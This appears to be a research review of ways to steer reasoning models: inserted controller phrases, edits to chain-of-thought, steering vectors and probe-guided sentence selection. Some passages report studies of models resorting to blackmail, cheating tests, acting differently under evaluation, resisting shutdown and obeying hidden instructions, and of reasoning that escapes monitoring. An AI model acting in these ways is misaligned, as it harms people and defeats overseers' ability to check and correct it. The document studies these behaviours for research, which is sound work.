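A fixed sentence does not adapt to the model's progress through a problem. Xia and colleagues built Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering (ACTS) to choose the words as the reasoning develops. A controller, which is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, guides a frozen model called the reasoner. Before each paragraph, the controller receives the question, everything the reasoner has written, its own earlier choices, and the percentage of the token budget that remained at each point. It then selects one of seven strategies and generates a short phrase to open the next paragraph.

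| Strategy | What the next paragraph should do | Example of an opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Restate or clarify the problem | "Let me rephrase the problem." |
| Plan | Choose an approach or divide the problem | "First, I need to find" |
| Execute | Carry out the algebra or logic | "Next," |
| Explore | Try a different approach | "Alternatively, let's approach it" |
| Check | Verify or correct earlier work | "Let me double-check" |
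| Summarise | Collect the results so far | "So we have" |
| Conclude | State the answer and end the reasoning | "Final Answer" |

The system inserts only the phrase into the reasoning, so the reasoner never receives the strategy's name or the remaining budget. The reasoner continues from "Let me double-check" to the end of the paragraph. The system then subtracts the tokens used from the budget, and the controller chooses again. When the controller chooses to conclude, or the reasoner ends its reasoning on its own, the reasoner writes the final answer.

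#### Training the controller

Because there were no recorded controller choices to copy, the researchers reconstructed them from existing solutions for the first stage of training. They took 7,500 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model labeled the strategy in each paragraph and extracted the paragraph's opening phrase. After filtering, 5,768 chains remained.

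These solutions had no token budget, so the researchers gave each one a budget equal to its own length. A paragraph halfway through a solution is labelled "50% remaining". This links the budget to a natural order of work, with understanding and planning near the start, checking from the middle onwards, and conclusions at the end. Those budgets alone would also have taught the controller to stop only when the budget ran out, so the researchers added copies with larger budgets, in which some solutions finished with up to 40% of the budget left. The controller learned to reproduce the strategies and phrases in the resulting 17,277 examples.

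The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a frozen 7-billion-parameter reasoner doing the mathematics. If $b$ is the fraction of the budget left at the end, negative when the reasoner has overspent, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. A correct answer within budget earns 1, and one that overspends by 40% earns 0.8. A wrong answer that exactly uses up the budget earns 0, but one that leaves 40% unspent earns −0.2. (In practice the system ignores deviations of up to 10%.) A correct answer earns nothing extra for leaving tokens unspent, so the formula does not reward brevity as such. The savings depend largely on the budget that the user sets.

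For each question, the system generated eight complete attempts and compared each attempt's reward with the average. Training then made the controller's choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Every choice in an attempt got the same credit, whether or not it had helped.

#### Gains and losses

The researchers tested the controller with three reasoners on four mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Each cell gives accuracy in percent without and with the controller, then the change in total tokens, including those the controller wrote.

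| Reasoner | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6 → 82.8 (−53%) | 28.0 → 36.7 (−38%) | 63.1 → 65.1 (−53%) | 42.5 → 45.9 (−64%) | 18.2 → 30.1 (−59%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.6 → 85.2 (−57%) | 51.3 → 60.0 (−37%) | 83.1 → 79.8 (−43%) | 59.6 → 58.1 (−51%) | 38.9 → 46.8 (−48%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2 → 95.2 (−37%) | 76.0 → 73.3 (−25%) | 89.2 → 86.7 (−20%) | 67.7 → 66.5 (−27%) | 58.8 → 58.6 (−32%) |

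The controller reduced token use in every case, but its effect on accuracy depended on the reasoner. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, lost a little accuracy on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter reasoner improved on AIME and GPQA but got worse on the other three benchmarks.

On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner attempted 30 problems five times each, so its rise from 51.3% to 60.0% amounts to 13 more correct answers in 150 attempts. Xia and colleagues chose the budget for this result after trying a range of budgets on the same problems, and 60.0% was the highest score among the five budgets reported for this reasoner. At the next lower budget, accuracy was 51.3%, the same as without guidance, with about half the tokens. That result may be a fairer estimate of what a user who chooses a budget in advance could expect.

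Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 85.2%, a loss of 37 problems out of 500. Much of this loss is probably due to the budget of only 1,580 tokens, since the reasoner alone used more than 4,300. With a budget of about 3,000 tokens, the weaker 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner lost less than one percentage point on the same problems. A controller also has little room to improve accuracy on an easy benchmark, because the reasoner alone already solves nearly every problem.

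On GPQA, the gains came mainly from cutting off confused reasoning, although the controller had seen no science questions in training. Without guidance, the reasoners' wrong attempts ran much longer than their correct ones. The smallest reasoner scored 18.2% unguided, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of its 12-point gain may come just from finishing more of its answers.

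The answer to one problem is the smallest positive multiple of 450 that contains only the digits 0 and 1, which is 11,111,111,100. The unguided reasoner found this number early but kept checking, miscounted the digits of 10,111,111,100, and switched to that wrong answer, using 11,178 tokens in total. With the controller, it reached the correct answer and stopped after 1,948 tokens. Problems like this, which the reasoner solved only with the controller, accounted for 28% of the tokens saved with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner. With Qwen3-8B, 42% of the savings came from problems that the model solved with or without the controller, where the controller only kept it from solving them again.

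#### Which parts matter

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the AIME test with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner and a budget of about 10,000 tokens.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 51.3% | 13,031 |
| Full controller | 60.0% | 8,200 |
| Full training, without the copies with larger budgets | 55.3% | 12,294 |
| Full training, without the penalty for stopping early | 46.7% | 5,550 |
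| First training stage only | 56.7% | 8,693 |
| First stage, one standard phrase for each strategy | 49.3% | 8,597 |
| First stage, phrases without named strategies | 51.3% | 8,028 |
| First stage, strategies chosen at random | 41.3% | 11,448 |

Most of the benefit came from the first stage, in which the controller only learned to imitate. The exact wording also mattered, since replacing the controller's phrases with the most common phrase for each strategy removed all of the gain. Having the controller name a strategy helped even though the reasoner never saw the name, perhaps because naming the next move helps the controller find a suitable phrase for it. With random strategies, the reasoner scored 10 points lower than with no guidance, so bad phrases can do harm.

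The controller uses the budget figure. When the researchers replaced it with random percentages, accuracy never rose above about 35%, whatever the real budget.

Running two models takes more computation per token than running one, but Xia and colleagues estimate that the combined system used less in total. It needed about 74% of the unguided model's computation with the two larger reasoners and 99% with the smallest, which is smaller than its controller. The estimate counts the tokens both models write but not the text the controller reads, so the true saving is smaller. Serving many requests at once offsets most of the added delay. On the same eight processors, the system produced tokens within 1% of the normal rate for Qwen3-8B and within 11% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

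The same controller also worked without retraining on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which used 18–20% fewer tokens while its scores fell by at most 2.5 points. Nobody has shown that it helps reasoning models that are much larger, and the results for Qwen3-8B suggest that stronger reasoners gain less accuracy from it. The user also has to supply the token budget, which is awkward when the difficulty of the problem isn't known beforehand. Some developers instead train the model to offer different levels of effort, and others control traits such as backtracking by adding vectors to the hidden state.

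### Reminders in the middle of the reasoning

Written guidance can target a model's conduct as well as its efficiency. In 2026, researchers compared three ways of editing a chain of thought while the model is generating it. Their experiments included a scenario in which DeepSeek R1 acts as an agent and may resort to blackmail, tasks in which a model may cheat to pass a test, and a model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated.

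In targeted substitution, a program searches the reasoning for warning phrases, such as "leverage" or "pressure" in the blackmail scenario, cuts the text off there and writes a prepared sentence in its place. In resampling, the program goes back to just before the warning phrase and has the model try again, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appears. In random insertion, the program inserts the same prepared sentence at random points without searching for warning phrases, on average about once in every 10% of the reasoning.

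Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution matched it only on cheating, perhaps because a word like "cheat" predicts the behaviour better than "pressure" predicts blackmail. The exact frequency of insertion was not important, since inserting the sentence about four times as often in the blackmail scenario gave similar results.

Resampling had little effect. The model usually avoided the warning phrase within one or two attempts, then did the same thing in different words. Best-of-N has the same weakness, whereas an inserted sentence can introduce something the model was very unlikely to write.

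The edits also improved on prompts that the researchers had already optimised over a few rounds, trying each candidate about five times. That is too few trials to tell good prompts from slightly better ones, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

Differences between the tasks may explain why random insertion succeeded in one experiment while a safety sentence worked best at the start in the other. A model can decide whether to refuse a request in its first few lines, whereas an agent working through a scenario may come to the harmful option late and more than once. Repeating the reminder also makes it more likely that one appears at the right moment. Neither experiment compared a single early sentence with several scattered ones on the same task.

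### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

All these methods change the text of the model's reasoning in the hope of changing the result, and in one editing experiment the result clearly changed. Developers had trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code whenever it believed it was being tested. When the model began to write a doubt about whether the use was real, the system replaced those words with a statement that it was. The model accepted the statement and wrote the code without type hints.

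A model doesn't always follow what appears in its reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models, altered them at five points, and let each model finish its own altered chain eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Some were noise, such as random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, and others were misleading, such as a false mathematical fact.

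The models nearly always recovered. In most cases, they reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for almost every problem. Failures were more common with smaller models and earlier changes. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between steps. After an irrelevant passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it.

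However, recovery took extra tokens. The table gives the average change in reasoning length for three of the models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change to the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| False mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% |
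| Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| Earlier reasoning paraphrased | −37% | −62% | −44% |

Paraphrasing (the last row) caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the meaning of the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These appeared in about 15% of sentences in normal reasoning and rose sharply after most insertions, but fell to about 7% in paraphrased reasoning. The models then continued in the same confident tone and usually stopped sooner, though two of the nine wrote much more. The comparison is slightly unfair to paraphrasing, which rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while the other changes affected one paragraph.

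Inserted words seem to change how a model works more easily than they change its conclusions about facts it can check. That would explain why ACTS gets results with phrases that contain almost no information. The type-hint example also fits, because a model can redo a calculation but can't independently check whether it is being tested.

Adding "Wait" helps a model recover from some flaws in its reasoning more than others. When von Recum and colleagues added it after altering the model's reasoning on logic problems, recovery from unrelated reasoning improved by up to 20 percentage points, but recovery from a wrong step or a false fact improved by only about one. The model may already question errors that bear on its problem, but it can follow unrelated reasoning for several sentences before noticing.

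Which model continued the reasoning also mattered more than which model began it. When QwQ-32B took over altered reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97% of problems correctly. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it solved 67%, only slightly better than the 65% it achieved with its own reasoning.

These results all come from problems that every model had already solved unaided, so the models had a correct method to return to. An inserted mistake may do more damage when the model is less certain. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on mathematical reasoning and found that inserted arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%. Skipped steps lowered it by 15%, and text that agreed with a mistaken suggestion lowered it by 7%. Larger models were generally less affected, but size gave little protection against mistakes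 in converting units. Letting a guide state facts or results in a small model's reasoning is therefore risky.

The model's answer also doesn't always follow its reasoning. The researchers who compared editing methods examined 30 cases in which targeted substitution had failed. In about 25, the program had missed the phrase it was searching for. In the other five or so, the reasoning followed the inserted text throughout, but the answer did not. A guide that checks only the reasoning would have counted those cases as successes.

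A more basic limit is that a model may not need to write its reasoning down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including their need to show their working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

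If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work between reading a question and writing its first word, a controller that acts between paragraphs cannot intervene in that work. It can still steer parts of longer tasks, since the model has to write at some point. But the experiments with inserted guidance used much weaker models, including reasoners of 8 billion parameters or fewer in the case of ACTS, and depended on those models doing most of their reasoning in writing.

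## Shifting the model's hidden state

Activation steering changes the model's hidden states directly, whereas an inserted sentence changes them through the tokens it adds. Steering usually means adding the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one layer while the model writes. This takes almost no computation, but a vector that is too strong turns the output into nonsense.

### Making a vector from contrasting texts

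The basic method compares the model's hidden states on texts that show a behaviour with its hidden states on texts that don't. ActAdd, an early version described in *VERS* (2026), used a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition averages the difference over many pairs, which cancels much of what is specific to any one pair.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied the recipe to three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

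1. **Collect.** The models worked through 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the parts of their reasoning that showed behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example.
2. **Average.** For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the labelled passages. They included the token just before each passage, where the model turns to the behaviour.
3. **Subtract.** They subtracted the average over the full dataset and rescaled the result to the length of a typical hidden state.
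4. **Choose a layer.** They estimated how much the vector from each layer would change the next-token probabilities and took the layer with the largest effect. They passed over the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly encode particular words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the choice was layer 12 of 32.
5. **Add.** During generation, they added the vector to the hidden state at that layer, or subtracted it to suppress the behaviour.

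In symbols, if $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the two averages and $\alpha$ is the strength,

$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. They counted how often each behaviour appeared, so the experiment shows control over the style of the reasoning, but not whether the answers improved.

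### How strength trades control for fluency

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the average state just before the model backtracks is (3, 1) and the average elsewhere is (1, 2), so the steering vector, their difference, is (2, −1). The model's current state $(x, y)$ is (0, 4). The model can write "So", with logit $y$; "Wait", with logit $x + y/2$; or "ibly", a word fragment that makes no sense here, with logit $x - y$.

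| Strength | State | "So" | "Wait" | "ibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 5) | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | (0, 4) | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 37% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| 4 | (8, 0) | under 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | (12, −2) | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The vector works as intended up to a strength of 2. Beyond that, the fragment's logit is higher than that of "Wait". It starts much lower but rises by 3 for each unit of strength, while the logit of "Wait" rises by only 1.5.

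Even the good settings are risky in a long text, because the small risk at each token adds up. If every token carried the same risk, a 100-token passage would contain at least one stray fragment about half the time at a strength of 1 and 99% of the time at a strength of 2.

The arithmetic is exact only for a vector added just before the output layer. A vector added in the middle of the network passes through many more layers, which can amplify it, change its direction or cancel it. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) reports that steering reasoning models with very large strengths severely degraded their language. Intervening on one group of layers reliably controlled the length of the reasoning, but extending the intervention to neighbouring layers raised the risk of collapse.

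### Vectors for checking, backtracking and length

In work on reasoning, researchers have mostly used these vectors to stop needless checking. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes a problem that a model normally solved in 17 steps. The model took 12 steps when the researchers suppressed detours, marked by words such as "alternatively", and 45 when they encouraged them. It reached the correct answer each time.

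*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses keywords to sort paragraphs of reasoning into those that carry out the work, those that check it, and those that switch approach. It computes a vector by subtracting the average hidden state for the last two kinds from the average for the first. It adds this vector only at paragraph breaks, just before the model starts its next step. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens, without and with the vector.

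| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 | 4,526 → 3,154 | 18.5 → 28.5 | 8,205 → 6,923 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4 | 3,389 → 2,661 | 44.5 → 51.7 | 6,856 → 5,974 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4 → 91.0 | 2,113 → 1,716 | 62.5 → 63.5 | 6,016 → 5,309 |

The vector came from mathematics problems, so the gains on LiveCodeBench's programming tasks suggest that rechecking works in much the same way in both domains. Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder method, lowering the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". It did nearly as well in one case, with the smallest model scoring 76.6% on MATH-500 with 3,340 tokens. On programming, the vector had a clearer advantage with the two smaller models.

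Keywords are an unreliable sign of what the model is doing. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had the model continue ten times from just before each of 541 places where SEAL's keywords had found checking or switching. At 93.3% of these places, the behaviour did not reliably return. On average it returned in one continuation in six, so averaging over all 541 places captures about a sixth of the possible signal without reducing the noise.

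Zhuang and colleagues kept only the places where the behaviour returned at least 80% of the time and removed directions that encoded the content of the question. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL's vector and 78.4% with the filtered vector. The same vector raised the accuracy of two related models from 66.2% to 81.6% and from 72.6% to 81.2%.

These gains probably come partly from the test conditions, because Zhuang and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, and shorter reasoning lets more answers finish. Xia and colleagues measured 83.6% for the same unguided model on the same benchmark, which is higher than the best steered result here. The filtered vector's improvement over SEAL's is better evidence, since both had the same limit.

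#### A vector for brevity

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a vector to shorten a model's reasoning. For each of 50 questions, they paired the model's own long solution with a concise one written by GPT-4o, then averaged the differences between the hidden states at the end of each. Adding the vector at every token shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K by 67% and QwQ-32B's on MATH-500 by 51%. Accuracy rose by 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively.

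They also replaced trial and error over the strength with a formula that keeps the KL divergence at each token below 0.001. If the curvature of the later layers is ignored, the formula reduces to

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{2\sqrt{0.001}}{\lVert Jv \rVert}$$

where $Jv$ is the change in the logits per unit of strength. The whole list of logit changes can then have a length of at most 0.063, which alters the odds between any two tokens by no more than about 9%. Small nudges can add up over thousands of tokens, but this is a very cautious limit. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), researchers tried the method with its calibrated strength on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and found essentially no change in accuracy or length. The formula protects fluency well enough, but it can't tell the user whether the permitted strength will have any effect.

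#### A vector for confidence

Models often keep checking an answer they never change. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it proposed it five to nine times before stopping.

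Wherever the model proposed an answer, the researchers appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the model's probabilities for the digits. They subtracted the average hidden state for low reported confidence from the average for high confidence. The resulting vector changed the reported number, as expected. Adding it right after a proposed answer also lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42.

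A vector that separated final answers from answers the model went on to question controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence vector did, but it barely changed reported confidence. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues infer that confidence influences whether the model commits to an answer, but add that models sometimes give up and commit without being confident.

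The researchers first steered the model continuously, starting at a proposed answer partway through the reasoning. Steering toward more confidence shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering toward less lengthened it by about 2,500, with little change in accuracy. In ordinary use, the positions of the answers aren't known in advance, so the researchers next applied a tenth of the full vector, starting either at the first token or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives average changes over five benchmarks.

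| Model | From the start: accuracy | Length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

The losses were mostly on harder problems. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start and recovered to 79.2% with the delay. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model commit to a poor approach when it should still be exploring. The delay doesn't always help. R1-Distill's score on the same problems fell further with it, from 60.8% to 58.3%, a difference of three answers out of 120 (four attempts at each of 30 problems).

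When the model was about to backtrack, appending a confident sentence made it end its reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering the final token of its proposal did. But subtracting the vector worked better than adding a sentence of doubt for making the model reconsider an answer it was about to accept.

### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

Most steering vectors come from text that already shows the behaviour. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong source, because a feature that is active when the text already contains a refusal (a detection feature) may differ from one that indicates a refusal is coming (a prediction feature).

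They tested four open-weight reasoning models on six behaviours. Three involved multiple-choice questions about preferring immediate rewards, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. The other three were complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, and siding with users most people had judged to be in the wrong.

When the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, between 23% and 88% of the prompts in a dataset, depending on the model and behaviour, produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't. To find where in a response the outcome was settled, they cut each response off after every sentence and had the model finish it many times from each point. They labelled each point with the share of completions that showed the behaviour.

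In one example, a model given a harmful request complied an estimated 70% of the time when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". The exact gap is uncertain because each estimate comes from at most 30 completions and the researchers chose the example as an illustration. Neither opening contains any sign of compliance that a detector could find.

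Labelling points this way is far too slow for everyday use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Their probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for the free-form tasks and 20 to 30 for the multiple-choice ones.

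For comparison, the researchers trained identical probes only on hidden states from final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. These detectors were much worse at predicting the outcome from early reasoning, but the gap narrowed towards the end and vanished in the answer. This is good evidence that a detector makes a poor predictor, but weaker evidence that the model stores two separate features. Hidden states early in the reasoning differ from those in the answer in many other ways, which could make a probe trained only on answers less accurate.

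*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) adds evidence that the early signal affects the outcome. Before a reasoning model had written any visible reasoning, simple probes of its hidden states could predict whether it would call an external tool. Adding a vector built from those early states changed the decision in some cases, whereas vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never did.

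### Keeping the sentence with the better forecast

Kortukov and colleagues steer by choosing among candidate sentences, without adding their prediction features to the model. In Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), the model writes ten candidates for its next sentence, and a probe uses the hidden state at the end of each to predict the chance of the behaviour. The system keeps the candidate with the highest chance, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent the behaviour, then repeats the process.

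This is stepwise best-of-N, and the probe estimates the value of the prefix, as a process verifier does. Like the guide in value-filtered decoding, the probe can be a very small network because its input is the model's hidden state.

The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each behaviour when FPCG steered against it, when there was no steering, and when FPCG steered towards it.

| Behaviour | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: against | None | Towards | gpt-oss-20b: against | None | Towards |
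|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 5.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 60.2 |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| Resisting shutdown | 22.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 63.3 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0 | 70.2 | 89.5 | 3.3 | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 28.2 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| Siding with users in the wrong | 13.8 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 86.7 |

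FPCG had less effect on gpt-oss-20b for most behaviours, particularly where the unguided model already behaved the same way almost every time. Choosing among ten candidates can't help much if they all lead to the same outcome. More candidates generally strengthened the steering, but even two made a noticeable difference.

#### The cost in quality

The researchers compared FPCG with ordinary vector steering based on the hidden states of final answers. For each behaviour, they chose the strongest setting that made fewer than an extra 10% of responses unusable. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, FPCG was stronger on three behaviours, comparable on one and slightly weaker on two. The difference in fluency was larger. Vector steering raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, in 9 of 12 cases, while FPCG raised it in one.

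| Model | Strength of control | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | About equal overall | FPCG better |
| Qwen3-14B | About equal overall | FPCG better |
| gpt-oss-20b | Vector stronger on three behaviours | Vector broke almost all outputs on the other three |
| QwQ-32B | Vector usually stronger | FPCG could steer resistance to shutdown, and the vector could not |

FPCG stays fluent largely because the model itself writes every candidate sentence, and choosing the best of ten can't make any sentence more than ten times as likely as before. A steering vector has no such limit and, as Kortukov and colleagues suggest, can push hidden states outside the range that ordinary text produces. FPCG can still degrade responses. When it steered gpt-oss-20b towards seeking wealth, 18% of responses had no usable answer, as did 15% when it steered the Llama model towards siding with users.

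The methods compared also differ in two ways at once, since FPCG uses a predictor to select text, while the vector uses a detector to alter hidden states. Testing a vector made from prediction features would show how much each difference contributed. For now, the choice depends on how much compute is available, because FPCG generates about ten times as much text as it keeps, while a vector adds almost no computation.

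### A separate shift for every position

*Minimally Invasive Steering* gives each position in the answer its own small shift, $u_t$, instead of using one fixed vector for every prompt and token. It adjusts these shifts to raise a reward for one prompt. Entesari and colleagues add each shift to the final hidden state, just before the output layer $W$, so they can calculate its effect on the logits without backpropagating through the rest of the network.

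The shifts start at zero. In each round the model writes $K$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the system updates every shift:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i - \bar R_i)\,W^\top\big(e_{y_t^{(i)}} - p_t^{(i)}\big) - \lambda F_t u_t\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar R_i$ is the average reward of the other answers. The term $e$ has a 1 for the token the answer used at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere, $p$ is the list of probabilities at that position, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely at the same positions if its reward is above that average, and less likely if it is below. In the experiments, the two smaller models used 16 rounds of 16 answers, and the system returned the best of all 256.

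The last term, $\lambda F_t u_t$, holds the shifts back. A simple penalty on the length of $u_t$ would treat all directions alike, but two shifts of equal length can have very different effects on the output. Entesari and colleagues instead penalise half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_t^\top F_t u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}\big[(W u_t)_i\big]$$

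This penalty is zero for a shift that raises every logit equally, because that leaves the token probabilities unchanged. For very small shifts, the penalty equals the KL divergence at that token, and Entesari and colleagues prove that its gradient also approximates the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole text.

The approximation quickly becomes less accurate as shifts grow. In the two-dimensional example, a strength of 1 gives a penalty of 0.33, but the true KL divergence is 0.72. The fragment "ibly" contributes less than 1% of that penalty because the unguided model almost never writes it, even though its probability reaches one half at a strength of 4.

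The next table compares penalties on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence is summed over answers of up to 512 tokens that the unguided model wrote. AISP is an earlier method that tries random shifts and favours those with high rewards.

| Method | Average reward | Combined length of the shifts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
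| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | – | – |

The variance penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty with less than a third of the KL divergence, so this constraint seems to have helped the search. However, the shifts are "minimally invasive" only in a relative sense. The formula for best-of-N gives a KL divergence of at most about 4.5 when choosing from 256 answers, roughly a tenth of the figure for these shifts. The two figures are measured slightly differently, but the gap is large. The penalty on length may have been too strong, since it allowed almost no movement.

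The method had the best result in six of seven tests, though in one of those it tied with best-of-N, with Llama-3-8B passing 73.3% of unit tests. Its largest gain on programming was with the smallest model, from 70.3% to 73.9%. On the open-ended prompts, the reward model that guided the shifts also scored the results, so over-optimisation is hard to rule out. The method also used more memory than best-of-N and has to repeat the whole search for every new prompt.

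### Do directions stand for concepts?

Many accounts of activation steering rest on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the idea that concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. In a strong form, the hypothesis also holds that moving further along a direction expresses more of the concept, and that adding two directions expresses both concepts.

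Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample to each. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards only one task at each of four strengths, with a different task each time. One of the tasks was a negative tone. He also trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

A mild version of the first result appears in the two-dimensional example, where one direction favours "So", then "Wait", then "ibly" as the strength rises, even though each logit changes linearly. Hewitt's result is more striking because each strength produces a coherent behaviour that a user might want.

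One could object that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, whereas an average over real texts might capture something the model uses. Hewitt replies that an average of hidden states is also an odd object, and that trained vectors often steer better while preserving quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define what makes a vector natural. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, since his experiments show that linearity can fail but don't measure how often.

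In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke ordinary steering vectors for 950 concepts into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes hidden states as combinations of many simpler directions. Across four steering methods and five layers of one small model, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoder might be at fault rather than the vectors, but the result doesn't support the idea that steering vectors and sparse autoencoders find the same concepts.

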